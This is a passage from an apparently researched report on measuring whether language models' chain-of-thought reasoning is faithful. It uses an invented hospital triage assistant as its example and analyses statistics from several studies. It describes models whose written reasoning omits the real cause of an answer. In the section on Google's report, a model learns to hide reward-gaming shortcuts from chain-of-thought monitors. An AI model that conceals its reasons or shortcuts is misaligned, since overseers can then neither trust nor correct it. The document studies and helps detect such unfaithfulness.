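With 120 questions, the Wilson interval for the original's accuracy runs from 24% to 40%, which includes the scores of all the other versions. Detecting a true rise from 31.3% to 33.3% would take about 8,600 questions per version without pairing.

Every version answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question makes small differences easier to detect. But REMUL's gain over the original is only two or three questions, which in a single run can't be significant under McNemar's test even if no other result changed. The largest gap among the five versions, about seven questions between the correctness and faithfulness rewards, would be significant only if those two versions differed on no more than 11 questions in total.

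The published figures are probably averages over several runs, since 31.3% of 120 is 37.6 questions. Averaging reduces the variation between runs, but the test still covers only 120 questions.

The hint scores are even less certain because they include only changed answers. The margin of error would be about 15 points if the hint changed 40 answers, and about 9 points even if it changed all 120. Every version in the table scores within that smaller margin of the original. Each version also changed its answer on a different set of questions, so a tester can't simply pair the results question by question.

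A tester can show this uncertainty by using the bootstrap to estimate how often each version stays on the frontier. If a version stays there in only half of the resamples, there is little reason to be confident that it belongs there.

The study has better evidence from ZebraLogicBench, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 32.6% | 67.3% |
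| Faithfulness reward | 28.9% | 70.6% |
| Correctness reward | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| REMUL | 35.7% | 70.1% |

The accuracy differences here are too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The two single rewards differ by 4.9 points in acknowledgement, which would be significant if the hint changed about 700 answers in each version, or about a fifth of them. REMUL's 2.8-point gain over the original would need about 2,100 changed answers to be significant. The evidence that the single rewards have opposite effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that REMUL makes a model more faithful.

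The direction of the results is consistent, though. The researchers repeated the experiment with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and REMUL raised hint acknowledgement for both models on all four test sets and accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. The eight comparisons aren't independent, because each trained model appears in four of them, and one lucky training run would improve all four.

Training with REMUL on questions from FOLIO, one of the test sets, raised accuracy on new FOLIO questions from 75.3% to 83.0%, but hint acknowledgement fell from 63.0% to 61.3%. Training on general questions had raised acknowledgement to 64.6%. With 202 test questions, the differences in acknowledgement could be due to chance, but a hospital that trains an assistant on its own records shouldn't assume that this will improve the assistant's explanations as well as its advice.

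### A method that improved both, under another definition

*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy and faithfulness can rise together. The paper defines effectiveness as the accuracy a model gains by reasoning before it answers. In its tests of four open models, reasoning helped most with mathematics and least with common-sense questions, and it sometimes reduced accuracy on easy questions.

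Reasoning counts as faithful here if it agrees with the answer, so correct reasoning with a wrong answer is unfaithful, and so is wrong reasoning with a correct answer. Researchers checked 50 outputs by hand for each of six datasets. On one set of logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave correct answers after wrong reasoning in 17 of 50 cases. The researchers' analysis suggests that the reasoning had left out a fact from the question, which the model then used when it answered.

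In the QUIRE method, the model first gives a provisional answer, and software estimates which statements in the question influenced that answer most. The software adds those statements to the prompt as reminders, and the model writes several new chains of thought. A vote among these chains decides the final answer, with more weight given to chains that draw more information from the question.

Li and colleagues compared QUIRE with self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. On 400 questions from the same logic dataset, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.0% and the faithfulness score from 83.6 to 89.2. On 500 questions from another, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.0%, but the faithfulness score rose only from 57.8 to 58.0.

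The faithfulness score partly measures accuracy. If *B* is the similarity between a model's reasoning and a reference solution, on a scale from 0 to 1, then each case scores

*B* if the answer is correct, and 1 − *B* if it is wrong.

A chain of thought with a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.87 if its answer is correct and 0.13 if it is wrong, so correcting the answer adds 0.74 even if the reasoning stays the same. At that similarity, QUIRE's 1.8-point gain in accuracy would by itself account for about 1.3 points of its 5.6-point gain in faithfulness. Most of the rest comes from reasoning that is more similar to the reference.

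Neither part shows what produced the answer. If the invented assistant recommends admission because of a nurse's remark but cites the low oxygen level, the output is faithful under this definition but would be unfaithful under a hint test. The result therefore doesn't contradict the trade-off in the REMUL study. QUIRE may well improve reasoning faithfulness too, since it shows the model again the statements that influenced an answer, but to confirm this a tester would have to change those statements and check whether the explanations change to match.

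### What rewards for correct answers do to faithfulness

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports the 10-to-14-point loss in faithfulness. It compares published versions of two small open models from before and after their developers added reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct answers. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Each score covers thousands of cases, so sampling error can't explain the drops.

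One test inserts flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning. For example, if the model would normally recommend admitting a patient, the inserted text might be an argument that she is well enough to go home. The model passes if it accepts the argument and recommends discharge. It fails if it goes along with the argument but then recommends admission without explaining why, because its reasoning and its advice disagree.

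In a third response, which is harder to classify, the assistant points out the flaw and recommends admission as before. This output is consistent, but the formula counts it as a failure because the inserted text changed neither the assistant's reasoning nor its advice. A hospital would want this response, so if training on correct answers makes a model better at spotting errors, part of the measured loss could be an improvement. Such improvement is probably not the largest part of the loss, since most failures across the 12 models in the study were inconsistencies.

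The loss also didn't always occur. A version of MiMo-7B trained with reinforcement learning, but without earlier training on example solutions, scored 58.7%, almost the same as the base model's 59.3%. The developers' versions may differ in their training data as well as their rewards, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the reward.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for correct answers only. The effect of the reward was mixed. A version of the early-answering score fell on 19 kinds of puzzle, and on 17 kinds it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

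Their explanation is that the model could learn many of the puzzles without reasoning. On the puzzles where both scores had ended up low, training it to answer directly worked about as well as training it with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning led to accuracy about 18 points higher. A hospital can run a similar check by comparing the assistant's accuracy with and without reasoning. If the two are equal, the written reasoning may not be helping the assistant reach its answers.

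Yu and colleagues then added one of the two faithfulness scores to the reward, with the same weight as correctness. Both faithfulness scores rose and accuracy stayed about the same, unlike with REMUL's combined reward. The two studies used different models, tasks and weights, so they don't show which difference mattered. Training on a few dozen worked examples before the reinforcement learning also helped. On eight puzzles where reasoning had mattered little, training on 64 examples from a stronger model raised the early-answering score from about 0.05 to 0.4 and improved accuracy.

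Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward unchanged and instead change how the model learns from it. In one version, training can't directly strengthen the connections that carry information straight from the prompt to the answer, which encourages the model to use its written reasoning. They report that their methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

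Some results described as faithfulness concern a different property. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, addresses something closer to source faithfulness. It penalises reasoning steps that the evidence doesn't support, and reports fewer hallucinations with equal or better accuracy.

Comparisons between different companies' models are weaker evidence about training because the models also differ in many other ways. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a step changed the answer most often for models trained with reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict the results of Han and colleagues. However, they inferred Grok-4's type of training partly from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

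Basu and Chakraborty also tried changing only the prompt, which takes much less compute than training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A developer might try to improve a model by penalising bad reasons in its chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that did this by accident. A penalty meant to stop the model from getting rewards without doing the task properly also applied to what it wrote in its chain of thought.

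*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement during the same period.

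In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty had caused it to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple enough to worry about. If the hospital's developer penalised every explanation that mentioned the 17 visits, the assistant could learn to leave them out and still send the patient home because of them. To detect this, the hospital would have to delete the line from the record and check whether the advice changed.

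### A faithfulness score that rose with the number of samples

Self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, could also affect how faithful and effective a model's reasoning is. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested it on 100 school maths problems, with four models solving each problem once, five times and 20 times. For every chain of thought, Mehta also asked the model for a direct answer without reasoning. The chain scored 1 for faithfulness if the two answers differed and 0 if they matched.

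| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks and second-guesses correct answers when it has to produce several chains. But each chain comes from a separate request with the same prompt, which includes neither the other chains nor their number. The average score per chain should therefore be about the same for one chain as for 20, though more chains make the average more precise.

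Chance can't explain the jump from 0.270 to 0.891 either. With one chain per problem, 0.270 means 27 of 100, which has a Wilson interval of 19% to 36%. The paper's own interval is about half as wide, and 0.891 is far outside both.

Unlike a score for each chain, a score for the final vote could depend on the number of chains, and it would probably fall as chains were added. If each chain had a 73% chance of matching the direct answer, the majority of five would match it about 87% of the time, and the score would fall from 0.27 to about 0.13.

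Something other than the number of chains must therefore have changed between the batches. Answer extraction is an obvious possible cause. Mehta's software looks for an answer in a box, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the text. The paper doesn't explain how it scores a missing answer. If software finds no answer in a chain, or picks up the wrong number, the result won't match the direct answer, and the chain will look faithful.

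Such errors have produced similar results before. Basu and Chakraborty found that their software had misread Claude's answers in a news classification task. After they fixed the error, accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and the share of steps that seemed necessary fell from 73% to 3.5%.

However, misread chains alone don't explain Mehta's figures well. To raise the score from 0.270 to 0.891, extraction would have to fail on about 85% of the chains. If those failures were random, all five chains would fail on 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the problems, and accuracy couldn't stay near 74%.

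Failures in the *direct* answers are a better explanation, because those answers don't count towards accuracy. If many of them came back empty or unreadable in the larger batches, faithfulness would rise and accuracy would stay about the same. Without the raw outputs, this remains a guess. The reported score of 74.3% is another sign of a data problem, because it isn't possible on 100 problems. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 74 correct answers.

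This check is easy to run. A tester generates one set of 20 chains per problem, collects one direct answer per problem, and calculates the score from the first chain, the first five and all 20, recording missing answers separately. If the three scores still differed by more than chance would explain, the calculation would have to be wrong. Until someone does this, the jump isn't evidence of a trade-off, and a hospital shouldn't choose or reject a model because of it.

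### Choosing when accuracy and faithfulness disagree

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful discharges per 1,000 patients who need admission | 30 | 40 |
| Changed recommendations whose explanation cites the 17 visits | 55% | 92% |

Both systems meet the hospital's 5% limit on wrongful discharges, but only B meets its 90% minimum for reasoning faithfulness. Averaging accuracy and faithfulness into one score would favour B simply because the systems differ more in faithfulness than in accuracy, and the score would not reflect the harm either system does.

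The hospital should check how certain each difference is. Detecting a difference between 3% and 4% requires about 5,300 patients per system without pairing, but 60 changed recommendations per system would be enough to confirm the gap in faithfulness. The hospital may therefore be weighing a clear gain in faithfulness against an uncertain loss of accuracy. It can't treat the loss as zero, because ten more wrongful discharges per 1,000 patients could mean deaths.

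The choice then depends on how people use the reasons. If doctors use them to decide when to overrule the assistant, the comparison should be between the numbers of patients still wrongly discharged after the doctor's review. If doctors overrule 30% of A's 30 wrongful discharges, 21 remain. To do as well with B, they would have to overrule 19 of its 40, or 48%. Faithful reasons might help them do that, but only a trial with doctors can show whether they do. The trial should also count how often doctors overrule correct advice, since a faithful reason can look weak even when the advice is right.

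If doctors only use the listed findings to locate facts in the record, A is the better choice. The hospital should then label them as findings and stop claiming that they explain the advice. An investigator looking into a wrongful discharge could still rerun A on the patient's record, changing one fact at a time. That takes longer than reading an explanation, and it works only if the hospital has kept the record, the prompt and the exact model version.

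## Checking that a reasoning-faithfulness score measures faithfulness

One of the hospital's two candidate systems had a reasoning-faithfulness score of 55% and the other 92%. That gap matters only if the score has construct validity, meaning that it measures faithfulness. It could instead be tracking accuracy, the length of the reasoning, or whether an explanation contains a certain word. Testers can check a score against explanations they have made faithful or unfaithful, against labels from human readers, and against other scores. Each check has exposed problems in common scores.

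### Explanations with known faithfulness

Diagnosticity is how often a faithfulness score ranks a known faithful explanation above a known unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) introduced it in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* for explanations that mark the most important words in a text. They had noticed that two scores could rank the same explanation first and last. They used random importance values as the unfaithful explanations and the output of established methods as the faithful ones. They acknowledged that the established methods' output was only very likely to be more faithful, because a guarantee would require a measure of faithfulness that everyone already accepted.

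Random text doesn't work as a written explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited the model's knowledge instead. Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They give one copy of a model the new fact that the capital is London, and another copy the new fact that it is Berlin. Both copies should answer "No". The explanation "No, because London is the capital of France" is then faithful for the London copy and unfaithful for the Berlin copy. The tester scores both explanations with the London copy, repeats this for *N* pairs, and calculates

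*D* = (1 / *N*) · Σ [*F*(*u*ᵢ) > *F*(*v*ᵢ)].

*F*(*u*ᵢ) is the score of the faithful explanation in pair *i*, and *F*(*v*ᵢ) is the score of the unfaithful one. The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If early answering gives the London explanation 0.30 and the Berlin explanation 0.20, the pair counts as 1. If 150 of 200 pairs count as 1, *D* is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

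Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows results for the five scores that apply to reasoning written before the answer, with Qwen's figure first and Gemma's second. CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

| Score | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
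|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler text | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No score beat chance on every task with both models. The paraphrase score beat chance most often, in five of its eight results, but it never got more than 61% of pairs right. The filler-text score got 82% of the fact-checking pairs right with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, so validating it on one model would have badly misled a tester about the other. No score was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, but with only 200 pairs, a score had to get about 57% right to reach significance.

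The other two scores got between 0% and 8% of pairs right, and they look far worse than guessing because the formula counts ties as failures. One checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, and the other checks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Both can take only two or three values, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie. A yes-or-no version of early answering got 3% of Qwen's fact-checking pairs right, while the graded version got 75%. Testers should either report ties separately or count each as half a success, which would return the chance level to 50%.

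### Whether edited models provide real ground truth

The check is valid only if the edits work. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them, not the model's own. They judged an edit successful if the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. CC-SHAP's results of 0.32 and 0.94 on analogies are almost meaningless because it isn't clear which explanation was the faithful one.

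A high probability doesn't prove that the new fact produced the answer, either. When the researchers changed Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the filler-text result on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the early-answering result fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The good results may have depended on having the fact in the prompt, or the parameter edits may have been less successful. Results also tended to drop when Qwen wrote its own explanations, which often left out the edited fact.

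The unfaithful explanation in each pair also contradicts what the edited model has learned, so a score could rank the pairs correctly just by detecting false statements. The hospital is worried about explanations that are true but didn't influence the decision, such as "her vital signs are stable" for a woman whom the assistant sent home because of her 17 visits. A good result on edited facts would be weak evidence that a score can catch such explanations. A bad result would be stronger evidence that it can't, since a contradiction should be easier to detect than a true statement that had no influence.

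### Comparing scores with human labels

The best-known set of human faithfulness labels is *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models produced on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as a missing step or an explanation that discusses only the chosen option. They could label wrong reasoning as faithful if the model seemed to have relied on it.

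The experts then discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't settle. The published agreement is very high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but it describes the labels after those discussions, so it doesn't show how often two people working alone would agree.

The benchmark compares 11 detection methods by their F1 scores, which depend on how common unfaithful reasoning is. On algebra questions, the best judge model scored 73.3% on Qwen's reasoning and 41.6% on Gemini's. But the score for random guessing also fell, from 40.7% to 13.6%, so part of the drop is probably because Gemini had fewer unfaithful chains of reasoning.

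AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the score tends to rank explanations backwards. Suppose two unfaithful explanations get suspicion scores of 90 and 60, and three faithful ones get 70, 30 and 20. The unfaithful explanation scores higher in five of the six pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful explanation, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. *BUMP* (2022) used AUROC to compare scores for the faithfulness of summaries because it doesn't require the tester to choose a cut-off.

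Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited FaithCoT-Bench this way. Their step-removal results cover 633 chains from two open models, and they ran GPT-4o-mini as a judge on all 1,303 fully labelled chains.

| Signal | Chains | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Step removal | 633 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
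| Number of steps | 633 | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 633 | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Whether the answer was wrong | 633 | 0.696 | – | – |
| Judge model | 633 | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Judge model | 1,303 | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. In the full set, 261 of the 382 unfaithful chains (68%) ended in a wrong answer, and 668 of the 921 faithful ones (73%) ended in a right one. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.70. This signal can't be used as a detector because it requires the answer key, but it is a useful minimum, since a faithfulness score that does no better may just be measuring accuracy.

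Only the judge model exceeded it. The judge never saw the correct answers, but its scores partly predicted which answers were wrong. On wrong answers alone, its AUROC fell to 0.679, meaning it ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order. That is a serious limitation for an investigator reading the assistant's explanation after a wrongful discharge. Counting the steps that an entailment model marked as unsupported did no better than counting all steps, and the *share* of unsupported steps did no better than chance.

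The labels are less settled than the three decimal places suggest. Until the maintainers corrected it, the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the last two columns of the table. The counts also differ between versions. In the original paper, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, and from its counts, the AUROC for predicting unfaithfulness from a wrong answer would be about 0.64 instead of 0.70.

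### Why good reasoning can survive the removal of a step

The deletion test by Basu and Chakraborty counts changed answers. The step-removal score in the audit instead averages the change in the probability *P* of the original answer *a* over all *T* steps:

score = (1 / *T*) · Σ |*P*(*a* | all steps) − *P*(*a* | all steps except *i*)|.

Suppose a faithfulness score measures how much the probability of an answer drops when a tester deletes a reasoning step, and a larger drop is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. This score can rate a guess above a real calculation. Suppose one model knows how to calculate a heparin dose and writes out the multiplication. If a tester deletes a line, the model can redo it, so the probability of "1,500 units" drops only from 0.98 to 0.96. A second model can't do the calculation, so it guesses 1,500 and writes steps that lead there. If a tester deletes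 one of those steps, the model can't fill the gap, and the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.50. If every step behaves like this, the real calculation scores 0.02 and the guess scores 0.40.

Angdembay and colleagues offer this explanation for the AUROC of 0.349, and their averages fit it. Right answers with faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average, while the other three combinations of correctness and faithfulness averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.651, but a tester would need labels to know to reverse it. Even then, the score would be no better than knowing which answers were wrong.

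The researchers also ran a version without human labels. They took maths problems that two small models had got wrong, added a hint that gave the right answer, and kept the reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They compared it with reasoning on problems the models had solved unaided. Step removal again usually scored the hinted reasoning as more faithful than the unaided reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

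The researchers acknowledge that this confirmation is less independent than it appears. The problems a model solved without help are also the ones where it should be able to replace a missing step. Llama also solved 59% of its hinted problems when it tried again without the hint, so in some cases the hint may not be what changed the answer.

### What people can judge without seeing inside a model

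The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench saw a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues object that people can't meaningfully judge whether such a text reflects the model's hidden calculations (*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, 2026). Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, make the same objection.

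An expert who read "her vital signs are stable, so she can go home" would probably call it faithful, because the expert couldn't tell from the text that the 17 visits changed the advice. The same expert might mark down an explanation that gives the real reason but skips an obvious step. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's reasoning, and they describe the visible signs as practical substitutes. A judge model may therefore do well on their benchmark partly because it relies on the same signs as the experts. The experts may also have known which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their labels.

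Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than the surface of the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal states, and it separated faithful from unfaithful wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67. A classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. They found no significant difference for Qwen using the same method.

They also told seven models to justify a given answer, and classifiers could distinguish this reasoning from genuine solutions in every model. But the Llama and Qwen classifiers didn't work when tried on the human-labelled chains. Classifiers trained on Llama's hint cases transferred modestly to its wrong answers. Unfaithful reasoning produced on instruction may therefore be a poor sample of what models do unprompted, and the explanations written for edited models could have the same weakness.

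People can judge what an explanation says more reliably than what caused the advice. A doctor can see whether the explanation gives the visits as a reason, but not whether they produced the advice. In a hint test, changing the record has already revealed the influence, so the reader only has to classify the text.

### Three classifiers and one set of answers

Classifying the text is harder than it seems. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 switched answers from *Lie to Me*. The first searched the reasoning for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three judge models vote on the cases without a match. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, was the judge model from *Lie to Me* and required the reasoning to depend on the hint.

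| Classifier | Hint acknowledged | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pattern search | 74.4% | 97.5% (1st of 12) | 66.5% (9th) |
| Search plus vote | 82.6% | 98.9% (1st) | 71.9% (9th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 68.3% (7th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

A buyer who wanted the most faithful model would choose Qwen3.5-27B based on two of these classifiers and reject it based on the third. DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 94.8% with the search-plus-vote classifier and 74.8% with the Claude classifier, although both scored the same reasoning.

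Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For hints that gave a professor's opinion, search plus vote found an acknowledgement in 97.2% of 2,034 cases, while Claude found one in 53.9%. The two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases. If their verdicts were independent, both would be "yes" in 0.972 × 0.539 ≈ 52.4% of cases and both "no" in 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 1.3%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 53.7%. This gives *κ* = (0.565 − 0.537) / 0.463 ≈ 0.06, or almost no agreement beyond chance. The highest kappa for any kind of hint was 0.42.

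For the professor hint, only search plus vote found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. In a typical example from Young, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The text mentions the hint but doesn't present the answer as depending on it. Claude was not consistently stricter, though. It was more lenient on hints hidden in data tags, where it accepted vague phrases such as "the expected format" that the search missed.

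Young doesn't call any of the classifiers correct, and the study has no human labels to check them against. The hospital's claim requires dependence, but a mention can be enough for a monitoring program that only has to flag a suspicious influence.

The choice of scoring method could determine whether the invented assistant passes. Suppose that 56 of the 60 explanations for changed recommendations contain the word "visits" but only 33 give the visits as a reason. A keyword search would give a score of 93%, above the hospital's 90% threshold, while a reader checking whether the visits were given as a reason would arrive at 55%.

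### Whether gains on one score carry over to others

If several scores measured the same property, training a model to improve one should improve the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them, and trained the model to produce chains like the highest-scoring one. Then they measured the other scores.

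Four of the scores are based on early answering, inserted mistakes, paraphrasing and filler text. Training on one of these raised another in 45 of 72 cases on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other. Unrelated scores would rise in about half of the cases, so these four have something in common, but not enough for one to replace another. Training on the unlearning score raised scores of the other type more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases.

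Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that the two tests conflict, because a model scores well on the paraphrase test when its answer stays the same and on the inserted-mistake test when its answer changes. That explanation is plausible, but 8 or more falls out of 12 would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

Agreement between scores is also an imperfect check, because the scores can share a flaw. Training could raise both the early-answering and filler-text scores by making a model depend more on its written reasoning, even if that reasoning still left out the 17 visits. Sun and colleagues don't claim that their results validate any of the scores.

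Scores can also disagree when they come from the same internal data. Besides switching off shared features, Wang and colleagues measured how similar a model's features were with and without reasoning. When similarity was above the median, switching off the shared features had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

### Choosing and reporting a score

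For its reasoning-faithfulness claim, the hospital could proceed as follows. All its figures are invented.

1. **Write down what counts as faithful.** The hospital's claim already requires explanations to give the visits as a reason. This rules out a keyword search as the main classifier, and it rules out step removal and early answering, which don't show whether the explanation reveals the visits.

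2. **Have people classify the text first.** With only 60 changed recommendations, two doctors can read every explanation. They should work separately and calculate kappa before they discuss anything. If they agree on 54 of the 60, with 31 joint passes and 23 joint failures, kappa is about 0.80. A low kappa would mean that the definition needs rewriting.

3. **Test any automatic score on pairs from the assistant's own output.** For patients whose advice changes in nearly every run when the line is added, some explanations may cite the visits and others only the vital signs. Suppose a judge model, which doesn't know about the test, ranks 41 of 60 such pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and ties on 4. Counting ties as half gives 43/60 ≈ 72%, with an interval of about 59% to 81%. That is better than guessing but too unreliable to clear a single explanation.

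4. **Compare the score with trivial alternatives.** If the length of an explanation or the correctness of the advice predicts the doctors' labels equally well, the judge adds little. The hospital should report right and wrong advice separately.

5. **Repeat the check on shifted data.** In FaithCoT-Bench, the share of biomedical chains that Shen and colleagues counted as unfaithful was 20% on familiar questions and 74% on unfamiliar ones. This was the benchmark's smallest question set, but it is reason enough not to assume that a score validated on the hospital's records will work on the clinic's.

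6. **Report the range and the method.** The report should give the results from at least two classifiers, their exact prompts and versions, and the number of cases behind each percentage. A second classifier costs little. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude grade all 10,276 answers.

The hospital should use the same classifier and the same kind of hint whenever it compares its two systems. If a system scores above the 90% limit with one classifier and below it with another, it hasn't passed yet, and the doctors need to read the explanations that the classifiers labeled differently.

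## Checking the suite against real use and deciding on deployment

Even if every score in the hospital's suite measures what it is named for, the suite could still leave out part of the job or give results that don't hold once doctors use the assistant. Four kinds of evidence, all borrowed from psychological testing, can help check for these problems.

| Kind of evidence | What the hospital checks |
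|---|---|
| Coverage of the real task (content validity) | Whether the test records include every common kind of patient, note and decision |
| Agreement with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) | Whether systems that cope with edited shorthand also cope with the clinic's real notes |
| Separation from tests of other properties (discriminant validity) | Whether the faithfulness scores rank systems differently from plain accuracy |
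| Prediction of results in use (predictive validity) | Whether systems with better scores lead to fewer wrongful discharges |

### Coverage of the real task

To check coverage, the hospital can draw 200 recent patients at random and look for kinds of cases that are missing from the suite. Suppose 30 of these patients had laboratory results still pending when the doctor had to decide, but every record in the suite is complete. The suite then provides no evidence about how the assistant performs on roughly 15% of its work.

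Testing on all past patients avoids most gaps of this kind. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tests seven models on 39,375 cases from a Greek emergency department. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, assigned the same urgency level as the physicians in 61.7% of cases. The coverage is excellent, but some mismatches may be the physicians' mistakes rather than the models'.

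Coverage also includes who is asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and what users reported about themselves. About 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a dependent, so a test with only questions about the user's own symptoms would miss them. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. People may have brought harder questions to the newer models, so the rise doesn't show that the models got worse.

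Test results can also depend on how the model is accessed. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes sending the same 50 patient questions to OpenAI models through the programming interface, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, since each route can add different instructions, tools and safeguards. A hospital that tests through the programming interface but gives its doctors a chat window has not tested the product they will use.

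### The review of 445 benchmarks

Most published benchmarks provide little of this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences:

- 78.2% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
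- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

One of their examples is a set of questions reused from a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers. Medical teaching cases have a similar weakness, because their writers usually include the decisive fact.

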